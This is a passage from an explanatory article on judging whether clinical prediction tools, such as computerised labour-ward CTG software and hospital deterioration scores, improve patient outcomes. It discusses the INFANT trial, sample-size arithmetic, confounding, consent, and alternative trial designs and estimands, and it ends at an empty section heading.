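# Evaluating clinical machine-learning decision-support tools without randomised trials

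## What a hospital prediction tool does, and what it means for one to work

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives doctors, nurses or midwives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to them. Many of these tools contain a prediction model, an algorithm that turns measurements such as heart rate, blood results and age into an estimated risk. Developers increasingly build these models by machine learning, in which a computer works out from past patients' records which combinations of measurements tend to come before harm. For example, hospitals use the tools to warn staff that a ward patient is about to collapse or that a baby is running short of oxygen during labour.

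The standard way to find out whether something helps patients is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it. Most hospital prediction tools have never been tested this way, but hospitals use them anyway, so someone has to judge from other evidence whether they help.

### Two examples

During labour, staff often use cardiotocography (CTG) to record the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions continuously. Certain heart-rate patterns can mean that the baby is short of oxygen, which may show up at birth as abnormally acid blood in the umbilical cord (acidaemia) and in the worst cases ends in brain injury or death. The traces are hard to read. A January 2025 review, *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, reports that two professionals may interpret the same trace differently, and that one professional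 may interpret it differently on two occasions. It also reports that there are some 13 to 17 guidelines for reading the traces.

*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) describes INFANT, a program meant to help clinicians read fetal heart rate traces, which ran in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. The program first checks that the signal is good enough to analyse. It then measures the baseline heart rate, its variability, and the type and timing of any accelerations and decelerations, and grades the overall pattern. If the pattern is abnormal, it shows a blue, yellow or red alert, with red the most severe. INFANT doesn't advise clinicians on what to do next. It also doesn't consider how long the labour has lasted or how fast it is progressing, both of which could change how a clinician interprets the trace.

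Most CTG systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand, and Devoe (2025) points out in *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* that these systems are inadequate when a labour presents something the rules don't cover. Newer tools are designed to predict the outcome of labour. Fit4Labour, which a University of Oxford group is developing, combines computerised CTG with risk factors such as the mother's age and diabetes. It shows a green, amber or red category and a numerical score for the risk of severe harm, meaning seizures, brain dysfunction, or death during labour or soon after birth (Tome, Laurent and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*).

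A patient on a general ward who seemed stable can deteriorate and have a cardiac arrest, need intensive care or die. Signs often appear hours beforehand. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response team, staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse, and a ward alert is meant to call them sooner. One widely available alert is the Epic Deterioration Index, which is part of the electronic records software that Epic sells. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* describes hospitals where a score in the highest band automatically notifies the team.

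### Measuring accuracy

Whoever installs a tool like this has to choose an alert threshold, the lowest predicted risk that triggers an alert. Suppose a tool runs during 10,000 births and 100 of the babies have acidaemia. (Brocklehurst and colleagues assumed this 1% rate for a cord blood pH below 7.05 when they planned their study.) At the chosen threshold, the tool flags 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. It raises no alert for 8,910 of the other 9,900 babies, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is 90%.

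The tool detects 80 of the 100 babies with acidaemia, but it also sets off alerts for 990 babies without it. Staff therefore face 1,070 alerts, of which 80 are correct. This share, 7.5%, is called the positive predictive value. It is low because acidaemia is rare, so even a modest error rate among thousands of unaffected babies produces far more false alerts than true ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the 100 affected babies.

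Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare models without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, which is called discrimination. It doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the model would rank patients exactly as before and keep its AUC, but a 10% alert threshold would catch only patients whose true risk is 20% or more.

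In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six ward scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. They tested how well each score predicted, up to 24 hours ahead, that a patient would die on the ward or go from there to intensive care, which happened in 4.6% of the stays.

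| Score | Kind | AUC | Median warning time at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | simple points score | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | simple points score | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | simple points score | 0.757 | 5 hours |

NEWS, which a nurse can add up without a computer, did better than two of the three commercial AI scores. Its AUC was practically the same as the Rothman Index's, but its median warning time was eight hours, compared with zero for the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues counted an event as zero hours' warning if the score never reached the threshold, so the medians reflect missed cases as well as late ones. That difference matters a great deal on a ward, and the AUC doesn't show it. False alarms were common with all six scores.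 Even eCARTv5, the best of them, had a positive predictive value of only 23% at the high-risk threshold, and the Epic index had one of 6% at a lower, moderate-risk threshold.

### From a prediction to a healthier patient

Even an accurate tool helps a patient only if several steps succeed, and some cases fail at each one: someone has to see the alert, believe it, make a different decision because of it and carry that decision out in time, and then the action has to help.

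Some alerts never reach the person who could act on them. At the Yale hospitals, rapid response nurses received alerts on mobile devices at four of the seven campuses. Other alerts reach staff but are wrong. An expert on the INFANT study reviewed 473 readable traces and judged that the last red alert pointed to a valid concern about the baby in 58% of them. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat. After a few false alerts like these, a midwife has good reason to doubt the next one.

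An alert that staff do believe may still tell them nothing new. Software that imitates how people read the CTG is like a second reader with much the same instructions, an objection that *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* discussed in 2021. Care may also go wrong after staff recognise the problem, when a better alarm does little to help. Brocklehurst and colleagues had a panel of senior clinicians review the worst outcomes in their study. Where better care might have prevented the harm, staff had mostly recognised the abnormal trace but then failed to manage it properly.

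The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that a high AUC does not establish that the intervention an alert triggers is beneficial. In labour, that intervention may be an urgent caesarean, so too many alerts can lead to unnecessary operations and too few can lead to delay.

Simple numbers show how fast the benefit shrinks. Go back to the 100 babies with acidaemia, and say that staff act in time on 60% of the correct alerts and that acting prevents harm in 30% of those cases. The share of all harm that the tool prevents is then

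0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.144

or about 14 babies in 100. Better accuracy helps less than one might expect: raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% brings the figure to 17%. Getting staff to act on 90% of the alerts instead of 60% brings it to 22%, with no change to the model at all.

This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that nobody would have acted without the alert. If midwives would have spotted half of those cases and acted just as quickly, the tool's contribution falls to about 7 in 100. Staff may also act most readily on the obvious cases, which they were most likely to catch anyway. If staff also act on 60% of the 990 false alarms, 594 women get an intervention that cannot help their babies. This matters very much if the intervention is surgery, though hardly at all if it is a change of position.

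"The tool works" can mean that it is accurate, that it changes care, or that it improves outcomes. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. Past records can show that a tool is accurate, and counting what staff do can show that care has changed. Ease of use is a more modest finding than either. Midwives and doctors at two hospitals gave Fit4Labour a mean usability score of 85.8 out of 100 after trying it on invented cases, but Tome and colleagues say its effect on outcomes still needs testing.

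### Compared with what?

A tool has improved outcomes if patients did better with it than the same patients would have done without it. What would have happened without the tool is the counterfactual, which cannot be observed. Hospitals across NHS England already use NEWS2 to track their adult patients, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes, so the counterfactual there includes NEWS2 and the nurses' own judgement, and a new tool has to improve on both.

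Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a tool, so every study compares different patients, who may differ in ways that matter. For example, Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals that use the Epic index. After the alerts came in, the share of these patients' stays in which staff called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. But the hospitals had also trained their staff as part of the same programme, and the researchers think the benefit probably came from the combination of education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the team.

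This is confounding, which means that the compared groups differ in something other than the tool that also affects the outcome. The Epic index was among the least accurate of the six scores in the Yale comparison. A mediocre score may still save lives when it is connected to a good team, or the training may have produced most of the improvement. The New Jersey figures fit both explanations. Which one is true matters to a hospital that plans only to switch on the software, but may not matter to one ready to copy the entire programme.

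Confounding can also make a good tool look bad. If midwives turn on computerised reading mainly for the women they are worried about, those women's babies will do worse than others, however useful the alerts are.

Randomisation deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool. In the INFANT trial, a computer assigned 47,062 women at random to CTG with or without the software, and the two groups were nearly identical. In each, 59.2% of the women had labour induced. Previous emergency caesareans were also about equally common (5.4% and 5.3%), as was suspected poor growth of the baby (3.7% and 4.0%). An analyst could have adjusted for differences in any of these, but not for factors that nobody recorded, such as how tired the midwife was. Random assignment balances those too, on average. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and the confidence interval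 around the result allows for them. Any larger gap in outcomes must then come from the tool, but in INFANT there was no gap.

### How often anyone checks

Very few AI medical devices are known to have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, they could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another substitute for a health outcome.

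Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, so the count mostly covers software that reads scans and is only marginally relevant to labour wards. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registrations only in ClinicalTrials.gov, by following links in FDA documents, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. INFANT, for example, is registered elsewhere. Three is therefore quite possibly an undercount, though ten times that number would still be only about 2% of the devices. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may be no better tested. It omits tools that never went to the FDA, which, according to Edelson and colleagues, still included the Epic Deterioration Index in October 2024.

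Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, took a random sample of 109 articles published between 1995 and 2020, each presenting a new prediction model, and traced every later paper that cited them up to early 2022. Eighteen of the 109 models had a published external validation, which tests a model's accuracy on patients from another place or period. One had a published assessment of the effects of using it, even though Arshi and colleagues accepted economic analyses and simple before-and-after comparisons as well as trials.

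All 109 models used regression, an older statistical method, so they are not direct evidence about machine learning. They do show that models have reached hospitals despite a lack of testing. Arshi and colleagues also asked the developers whether their models were used on patients, and got answers for 34. Seventeen of these were in clinical use or had been. Of those 17, four had an external validation and none had an impact assessment.

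## Deciding whether a randomised trial is possible

People who decide against a randomised trial of a hospital prediction tool usually give one of six reasons: the harm is too rare, staff will apply what they learn from the tool to control patients, women in labour can't properly consent, withholding a promising tool is unethical, trials cost too much, or the model will change before the trial ends. Some trial statisticians regard most of these as excuses, but Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional trials are ill-suited to such tools. An evaluator has to decide early whether a randomised trial is possible, because every non-randomised design relies on assumptions that randomisation makes unnecessary.

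### The INFANT trial

The INFANT trial ran into most of these problems. Before commissioning it in 2006, the UK's National Institute for Health Research looked for trials of computerised CTG reading and found none. The trial enrolled 47,062 women at 24 maternity units between January 2010 and August 2013. These were all the units in the UK and Ireland that used Guardian, the bedside record system on which the INFANT software runs. Guardian displayed the CTG for every woman in the trial and, for half of them, also showed the software's alerts.

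Brocklehurst and colleagues counted an outcome as poor if a baby died during labour or in the first 28 days, needed cooling treatment for brain dysfunction, or spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit after showing signs of oxygen shortage at birth. Poor outcomes occurred in 172 of 23,263 babies with the software and 171 of 23,351 without it, or 0.7% in each group. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which is compatible with anything from an 18% reduction in the risk of a poor outcome to a 25% increase. At age two, the children whose parents returned a questionnaire had nearly identical average development scores in the two groups (98.0 and 97.2).

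The software changed care slightly. Staff took blood samples from the baby during 10.3% of labours with it and 9.5% without it. The rate of yellow alerts was 13% lower with the software than in the control group, where the researchers ran it on the stored traces afterwards. But a panel reviewed 71 of the worst cases and judged that poor care had probably or possibly affected the outcome in 14 of 35 with the software and 13 of 36 without it. INFANT tested only the alerts, because the software gives no advice and the trial gave staff no extra training in how to respond. A tool that recommends an action might do better.

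*Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018) reports that the investigators included the founder and an employee of the company that makes the software, so the disappointing result did not come from a team hostile to the product. INFANT is an expert system with hand-written rules, so its failure is weak evidence about whether newer machine-learning tools work, but the trial is much stronger evidence about whether such trials can be run.

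### Rare outcomes

Serious harm in labour is so uncommon that even a busy maternity unit sees only a handful of cases a year. A trial needs enough of them in both groups to tell a real difference from chance. The standard formula for the number of births in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk without the tool and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

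INFANT's planners expected a poor outcome in 3 births per 1,000 and wanted to be able to detect a fall to 1.5. The formula gives about 21,000 births per group, or 42,000 in all, and they planned for 46,000. Now suppose the tool prevents a fifth of the harm and the rate falls from 3 to 2.4 per 1,000. Then

n = 10.5 × 0.005385 / 0.0006² ≈ 157,000

and the trial needs about 314,000 births. The formula squares the difference between the two risks, so a modest reduction in the effect makes the trial very much larger.

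Reducing harm by a fifth is also more plausible than halving it. The trial protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), cites a national enquiry which found that adequate care would possibly have led to a better outcome in 28% of cases and probably in another 22%. To halve the harm, the software would have had to prevent it in all of those cases. The invented example in the previous section gave a reduction of 14%. If harm occurs in 3 per 1,000 births, detecting a reduction of that size would take about 660,000 births.

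The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on which outcome the researchers count. The table assumes that the tool prevents 20% of cases, and it uses outcome rates that INFANT's planners expected or that the trial later recorded.

| Outcome | Rate without the tool, per 1,000 | Births needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Brain dysfunction needing cooling | 0.8 | 1.2 million |
| Poor outcome, as INFANT's planners expected | 3 | 314,000 |
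| Poor outcome, as INFANT recorded it | 7 | 134,000 |
| Cord blood pH below 7.05, as INFANT recorded it | 19 | 49,000 |

Poor outcomes were more than twice as common as expected, so INFANT could have detected a fall of about a third. But 291 of the 343 affected babies were counted because of a stay in the neonatal unit. The other 52 died or had brain dysfunction needing cooling, 25 in the software group and 27 in the control group. These numbers are too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on the worst harms.

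The objection is sound for those harms. NIHR, the trial's funder, puts births in England and Wales at about 700,000 a year, and an estimated 60% of women in labour meet the criteria for continuous monitoring, according to Brocklehurst's protocol. A trial of 1.2 million births would have to enrol every eligible woman in England and Wales for nearly three years. Using cord blood pH as the outcome would make the trial small enough to run, but an abnormal pH only sometimes goes with lasting injury. The measurement is also often missing, and INFANT had no result for 38% of babies.

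None of this is a reason to prefer a study without randomisation. Rates vary by chance just as much in a non-randomised study, which usually needs more births because adjusting for confounding makes its estimate less precise. Its advantage is that it can use records of past births, perhaps for a whole country. A trial that randomises entire hospitals and takes outcomes from national records can include about as many births, but its researchers have to wait for them to happen.

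Deaths were not too rare for a trial on the wards in the New Jersey study, which included 23,132 patients. By the same formula, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,400 of them to detect a fall in deaths as large as the one in that study (from 23.1% to 18.6%), and about 13,500 to detect a fall of one tenth.

### Staff who learn from the tool

Midwives and doctors in the INFANT trial looked after women in both groups. A midwife who has seen the software flag a pattern may later spot it unaided in a woman from the control group. The control babies then benefit from the software too, and the comparison understates its effect. Devoe calls INFANT's results questionable for this reason. He also raises the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know researchers are watching.

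Brocklehurst and colleagues foresaw the learning problem when they planned the trial. They argue that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns however much training they get, so the software should still have helped the women in those clinicians' care. They report no measurements that would test this conjecture.

The panel's review is a better defence, because it mostly found mismanagement, which lessons in reading traces wouldn't have helped much. Mismanagement may have dominated because everyone had already learned to read traces from the software. But if that learning had greatly improved care in both groups, poor care should have contributed to the outcome in a smaller share of cases than before. The share was 38%, which Brocklehurst and colleagues describe as similar to earlier findings. Some learning probably happened, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

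If clinicians apply what they learn from the tool to control patients, and those patients get a share c of its benefit, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 − c of its true size. The trial then needs roughly 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients, which is about twice as many when c is 30% and four times as many when c is 50%.

Randomising whole maternity units prevents most of the leak, since everyone in a unit works either with the tool or without it. But births in one unit resemble each other, because they share staff, habits and a local population, so each extra birth there adds less information than a birth somewhere else. The sample size grows by a factor of

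1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of births per unit and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike outcomes are within a unit than between units. INFANT averaged about 1,900 births per unit. If ρ were only 0.001, a figure assumed here for illustration, the trial would have to be 2.9 times as large. Randomising by unit would then save births only if more than about 40% of the benefit leaked.

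If midwives learn to do most of what the software can do after working with it for a few months, a hospital may be able to get the benefit from a training course, without running the software for every birth.

### Consent in labour and in emergencies

A woman in strong labour may be in pain, frightened and exhausted, and nobody should give her a leaflet about randomisation while a doctor is deciding whether she needs an emergency caesarean. A patient who is collapsing on a ward may be unable to consent.

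INFANT's researchers got round this by having units give women written information during pregnancy, in some cases at the routine scan at 18 to 22 weeks. In early labour, a woman received the leaflet and a spoken explanation, and signed a form if she agreed. If staff later decided that she needed continuous monitoring, the midwife checked that she was eligible and still willing before Guardian assigned her to a group. Once a CTG had run for more than five minutes, Guardian prompted the midwife to consider the trial, so she didn't have to remember it. Two parents' representatives were among the investigators and helped to write the information for women, according to NCT, a British charity for parents.

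The procedure meant that the researchers had to leave 1,020 women (2.2%) out of the main analysis, mostly because their consent forms were missing or incomplete. Seeking consent in early labour can also miss women who arrive late. In a Tanzanian trial of a fetal heart monitor, *Effectiveness of a Novel Continuous Doppler (Moyo) Versus Intermittent Doppler*, staff failed to randomise some women because labour was too fast, and others because several women arrived at once. The trial's researchers warn that this may make their findings less generalisable. That is a fair concern about who the results apply to, but the two groups within the trial remain comparable.

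Obstetricians have been randomising women in labour since the 1970s. Brocklehurst lists nine trials, published between 1976 and 1993, that compared continuous monitoring with listening to the baby's heart at intervals. Together they included 18,561 women.

Trials of the fetal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the electrical activity of the baby's heart, were more invasive than INFANT because direct measurement requires an electrode on the baby's scalp. A trial in Plymouth, published in 1993, tested one form of ECG analysis in 2,400 cases. Another randomised 1,038 women to CTG alone or CTG with analysis of the PR interval, a timing within each heartbeat. It found no benefit for operative intervention or the baby's condition, according to Primary Care Notebook's *CTG vs. CTG plus PR interval analysis*. Brocklehurst and colleagues cite two trials of decision-support software. One, with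 7,730 women, tested software for the fetal ECG and found no evidence of a difference in acidosis. The other, a Bulgarian trial, had suggested a benefit for acidosis but had only 220 women. A hospital that had relied on the smaller trial would probably have bought software that did not reduce acidosis.

When patients can't consent in time, researchers can ask an ethics committee to waive individual consent, which is easier to justify if the tool poses little risk and the trial randomises whole wards. They can also use Zelen's design, in which a computer randomises all the patients first and staff then seek consent only from those assigned the tool. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as suitable for low-risk interventions. The other patients get their usual care, often without knowing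 that they are in a study, which some people find objectionable. The design also gives a weaker comparison if many patients refuse the tool, because researchers must still count them in the group assigned to it.

### Is it unethical to withhold the tool?

If a program spots dying babies hours before the staff do, a parent whose baby died in the control group would have good reason to ask why the hospital had left the program switched off.

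In 2009, someone could have made this argument about INFANT. In its developers' tests on stored traces, the software had matched expert obstetricians and done better than routine care. In one set of labours that ended in stillbirth, it would have flagged a need to intervene more than six hours before staff intervened, and more than two hours before the experts would have. It missed one death, fewer than the experts did. Brocklehurst thought it reasonable to expect that some such deaths could have been prevented. In the later trial, staff used the software for about 23,000 women, and their babies did no better than those in the group monitored without it.

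The ethical case for a trial rests on equipoise, which means informed clinicians, as a group, don't know or don't agree which option is better for patients. Assigning patients by chance wrongs nobody if the profession has no good grounds for preferring either option, even if an individual doctor has a strong hunch. INFANT's stored traces didn't settle which option was better, because they couldn't show how midwives would respond to the alerts.

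Switching on an untested tool for everyone is also an experiment, but without a control group. If false alarms push up the caesarean rate, staff may attribute the rise to older mothers or a new consultant. Patients in a trial have more protection. In the INFANT trial, an independent committee monitored interim results confidentially and could recommend stopping if one group did clearly worse, using a difference of three standard errors as a guide.

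Continuous fetal heart monitoring became part of ordinary care before its largest trial reported. Hospitals introduced it widely in the 1970s. The trial, run in Dublin and published in 1985, found no reduction in deaths around birth or in cerebral palsy, although pooled results suggested fewer seizures and fewer deaths from oxygen shortage. NIHR notes that British units still use it widely for women at higher risk.

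If several good studies have already shown that a tool prevents deaths, or if it is now the accepted standard, there is no longer equipoise, and researchers shouldn't withhold the tool from half their patients. They can still compare two versions of it. A high AUC is not enough to end equipoise, and neither is an anecdote about one baby the tool would have saved.

### Cost

INFANT took eleven years from commissioning to publication. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) says that studies of a model's effect on care often need a lot of time and money, especially if they are randomised, and advises researchers to check first that a benefit is plausible. That advice would prevent some trials with no realistic chance of showing a benefit, such as randomising 40,000 women to test a tool that flags only what staff already notice.

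Much of a trial's expense is optional. Guardian recorded labour data automatically, and Brocklehurst and colleagues had data on every eligible birth. They had more difficulty following the children to age two, when they obtained data for 56% of the families they contacted. A trial that stopped at discharge would have been cheaper but would have missed delayed harm.

Cost is a good reason for a single hospital not to run a trial. A unit with 5,000 births a year, 60% of them continuously monitored, would take 14 years to reach 42,000 monitored births. Cost is a weaker reason for a national health service. The NHS paid out or set aside £1.5 billion for obstetric claims between 1995 and 2005. A service with liabilities that large can afford to test whether a tool works before buying it for every labour ward.

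### Models that change before the trial ends

Fosset and colleagues make the most serious case against conventional trials. Patients, practice and record-keeping change, so a model's accuracy declines and its developers have to update it. A trial typically takes at least a year, often several, and its protocol usually fixes the model at the start. The results may therefore apply to software that nobody uses any more. Worse, if the protocol forbids recalibration, the trial tests a poorer tool than a competent hospital would run.

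Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial would suffer catastrophic confounding if the definition of the disease changed during it, because usual care and the outcome would both change midway. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An international consensus changed its definition in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

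If a clinical definition changes during a randomised trial, the comparison stays fair because the change affects both groups at the same time. The change may alter the size of the effect, and the researchers have to apply one definition to every patient. A study that compared the years before and after the tool was introduced would have a serious problem, because the effect of the new definition could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

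They also argue that a control group helps when the tool's effects feed back into its training data. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient survives, a model retrained on that record may learn that similar patients are at low risk. A control group supplies fresh records of patients whose care the tool didn't influence.

Updates remain a difficulty, but researchers can build them into the trial. They can define the intervention as the tool plus its maintenance, specify in advance what its developers may change and when, and compare that package with usual care. The result is an average over versions, so researchers could miss a bad one. Much of what they learn will still apply after an update, however, because recalibrating a model doesn't change whether midwives trust the alert or whether a surgeon is free.

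If a model changed so fast that last year's results were worthless, every other kind of outcome study would have the same problem as a randomised trial. A hospital that believed this about a tool would have no reason to expect it to help patients.

Despite their criticism of trials, Fosset and colleagues want them before deployment for new or high-risk models, including a randomised trial at several hospitals under everyday conditions. Only low-risk models that have passed external validation and behave stably would go into use with monitoring alone. They also describe a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes that matched specialists on stored images but failed in Thai clinics because of poor lighting and slow internet connections. This failure is a reason to run trials in ordinary clinics. An alert that may lead to an emergency caesarean is hard to describe as low-risk,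 so by their standards a new labour-ward model would also need a trial.

### Other ways to randomise

A classic trial assigns individual patients to a fixed tool or to usual care. Each alternative removes some obstacles and leaves others.

In a cluster trial, a computer randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the tool or not. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* treats this as the ideal design for measuring a model's effects, and van Kessel and colleagues recommend it for tools that support a group of staff. In a stepped-wedge trial, all hospitals start without the tool and switch it on in random order. For example, 24 maternity units could switch in groups of four every three months, so that all of them had the tool after a year and a half. This suits a manager who has already decided to buy the tool but can't install it everywhere at once. The weakness is that more births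 happen with the tool in later months, so other improvements over time can be mistaken for a benefit of the tool unless the analysis separates their effects from the tool's.

A hospital can also randomise as part of its routine quality improvement. It might send half of its alerts to the midwife alone and half to the midwife and the senior doctor, then compare how often staff act. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% with 90% power, it needs about 950 alerts in total. The example in the previous section produced 1,070 alerts in 10,000 births. Van Kessel and colleagues describe a related design, the micro-randomised study, which randomises the same person many times to measure short-term effects. Both designs can quickly show that staff are ignoring an alert, but not that babies are healthier.

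In an adaptive platform trial, researchers work under one continuing master protocol. They can add a new tool or a new version of a model as another group, drop an old one, and change the share of patients assigned to each as results come in. Fosset and colleagues favour this design because it allows for updates. Rare outcomes are still a problem, however. INFANT had about 94 poor outcomes a year across both groups, so researchers who ran a platform trial of the same size and replaced the model every year would learn very little about any one version's effect on babies.

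| Design | Obstacles it removes or reduces | Obstacles it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| By ward or hospital | Staff learning; often individual consent | Rare outcomes, made worse by similarity within units |
| Stepped-wedge | Objections to withholding the tool for good; staged installation | Rare outcomes; changes over time |
| Rapid quality improvement | Cost; delay | Effect on health; staff learning, if the same staff see both versions |
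| Adaptive platform | Model updates; the cost of starting each trial afresh | Rare outcomes; consent; staff learning |
| Zelen's design | Consent from control patients | Refusals; objections to enrolling people unawares |

### When "infeasible" or "unethical" is justified

Anyone who calls a trial infeasible should be able to produce a sample-size calculation. It should assume an effect that the tool could plausibly have and count the patients at every hospital that might join. It should also cover more than one outcome, since a trial too small to detect a difference in deaths may be large enough to detect one in acidaemia. If the trial still can't recruit enough patients before the hospital has to decide whether to use the tool, the claim is justified for that outcome. The evaluator must then show that the proposed alternative has access to more patients or answers a smaller question, because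 otherwise it will also have too few patients.

The evaluator should then go through the other randomised designs and state what, if anything, rules each one out. If staff would learn from the tool and apply those lessons to control patients, the evaluator can't randomise patients within a ward but may still be able to randomise wards. If the tool is being installed everywhere, it may still be possible to randomise the order of installation. Sometimes no randomised design is possible, for example because the tool has been running in every unit for years under a contract that no one can suspend, or because the evaluator has only old records and no say over who gets the tool.

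There are two acceptable grounds for calling a randomised trial unethical. The first is evidence about patients' outcomes strong enough that informed clinicians no longer disagree about which option is better. Accuracy on stored records is not enough. The second is that an independent ethics committee has considered and rejected an actual protocol, including a version with waived consent or staged installation. A developer's confidence in the product and a guess about what a committee would decide are not acceptable grounds.

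Suppose a labour ward with 3,000 monitored births a year has a new model that looks good on past records. The ward can't run a trial on its own with brain injury as the outcome. If 30 similar wards are about to buy the same model, they have 90,000 monitored births a year in total and could reach the 134,000 in the table in about eighteen months by randomising individual women. If the ward has no partners and must decide by spring, a trial of outcomes isn't possible, but the ward could still randomise who receives the alerts and find out within months whether anyone acts on them.

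## Stating the effect to be estimated

Anyone who plans a randomised trial has to decide who joins it, what each group gets and when follow-up starts. Someone with a database of past births can start calculating without deciding any of this, and may end up estimating an effect that nobody wanted to know.

"Tool versus usual care" is too vague to define the effect being estimated. For software that recommends an urgent caesarean when the predicted risk of acidaemia is high, "with the tool" might mean that the software was running in the room, that the doctor read the recommendation, that the doctor agreed with it, or that the operation took place. Each of these would have a different effect on babies. "Usual care" is equally vague, and Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, ask researchers who use the term to describe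 what it consists of. Statisticians call the exact effect a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Stating it means specifying the patients, the strategies compared, the outcome and the time period.

### Five strategies

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, split the use of a prediction model into steps and give each a letter. For one woman in labour:

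- M is 1 if the recommendation enters the clinician's decision and 0 if it doesn't. If the software is running but nobody reads it, M is 0.
- R is the recommendation: 1 (operate) if the predicted risk reaches the threshold, otherwise 0.
- D is the clinician's decision, which may differ from R.
- A is the treatment the woman receives. It differs from D if, say, the doctor orders a caesarean but the operating theatre is occupied or she declines.
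- Y is the outcome, here 1 if the baby has acidaemia.

They then define five strategies for the same patients and the same model.

| Strategy | Model used? | Clinician's decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | No | Own judgement | As far as conditions allow |
| g₁ | Yes | Follows every recommendation | Always |
| g₂ | Yes | May modify the recommendation | Always |
| g₃ | Yes | Follows every recommendation | As far as conditions allow |
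| g₄ | Yes | May modify the recommendation | As far as conditions allow |

V(g) is the average outcome if staff used strategy g for everyone in the target population. The effect of real-world use is V(g₄) − V(g₀). If 70 babies in 10,000 would have acidaemia without the model and 62 with it, the effect is 0.0062 − 0.0070 = −0.0008, or 8 fewer cases per 10,000 births.

If a developer reported V(g₁) − V(g₀) instead, the reported effect of the software would include the benefit of a theatre that is always free, because g₁ assumes that staff carry out every decision, while g₀ leaves some women waiting for a theatre. Other comparisons are useful for different questions. V(g₄) − V(g₂) is the effect of the constraints, which matters to a hospital considering paying for a second theatre team. V(g₄) − V(g₃) is the effect of letting doctors overrule the model, and it may well be favourable, because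 some recommendations are bad.

Even g₄ overstates the benefit on most wards, because it sets M to 1 for every patient. If doctors read only 60% of the recommendations, and those patients are typical, switching on the software prevents 4.8 cases per 10,000 rather than 8. A manager deciding whether to install it needs the smaller number. Yang and colleagues also leave out effects that don't pass through an individual recommendation. Midwives who have learned from the software, as some probably did in INFANT, may decide differently even when M is 0.

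A result from Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan (2026), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives a quick check on any claimed benefit. When they compare two rules for choosing treatment, the whole difference in outcomes comes from patients for whom the rules choose differently. The effect is therefore

share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of the change in those patients

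If the software changes treatment for 100 women in 10,000 and prevents 8 cases, 8% of those changes prevent a case. The other 9,900 women contribute nothing to the effect because their treatment is the same. If evaluators report 8 prevented cases when only 5 women were treated differently, they have made a mistake or found an effect that didn't come from treatment.

### Agreement and adherence

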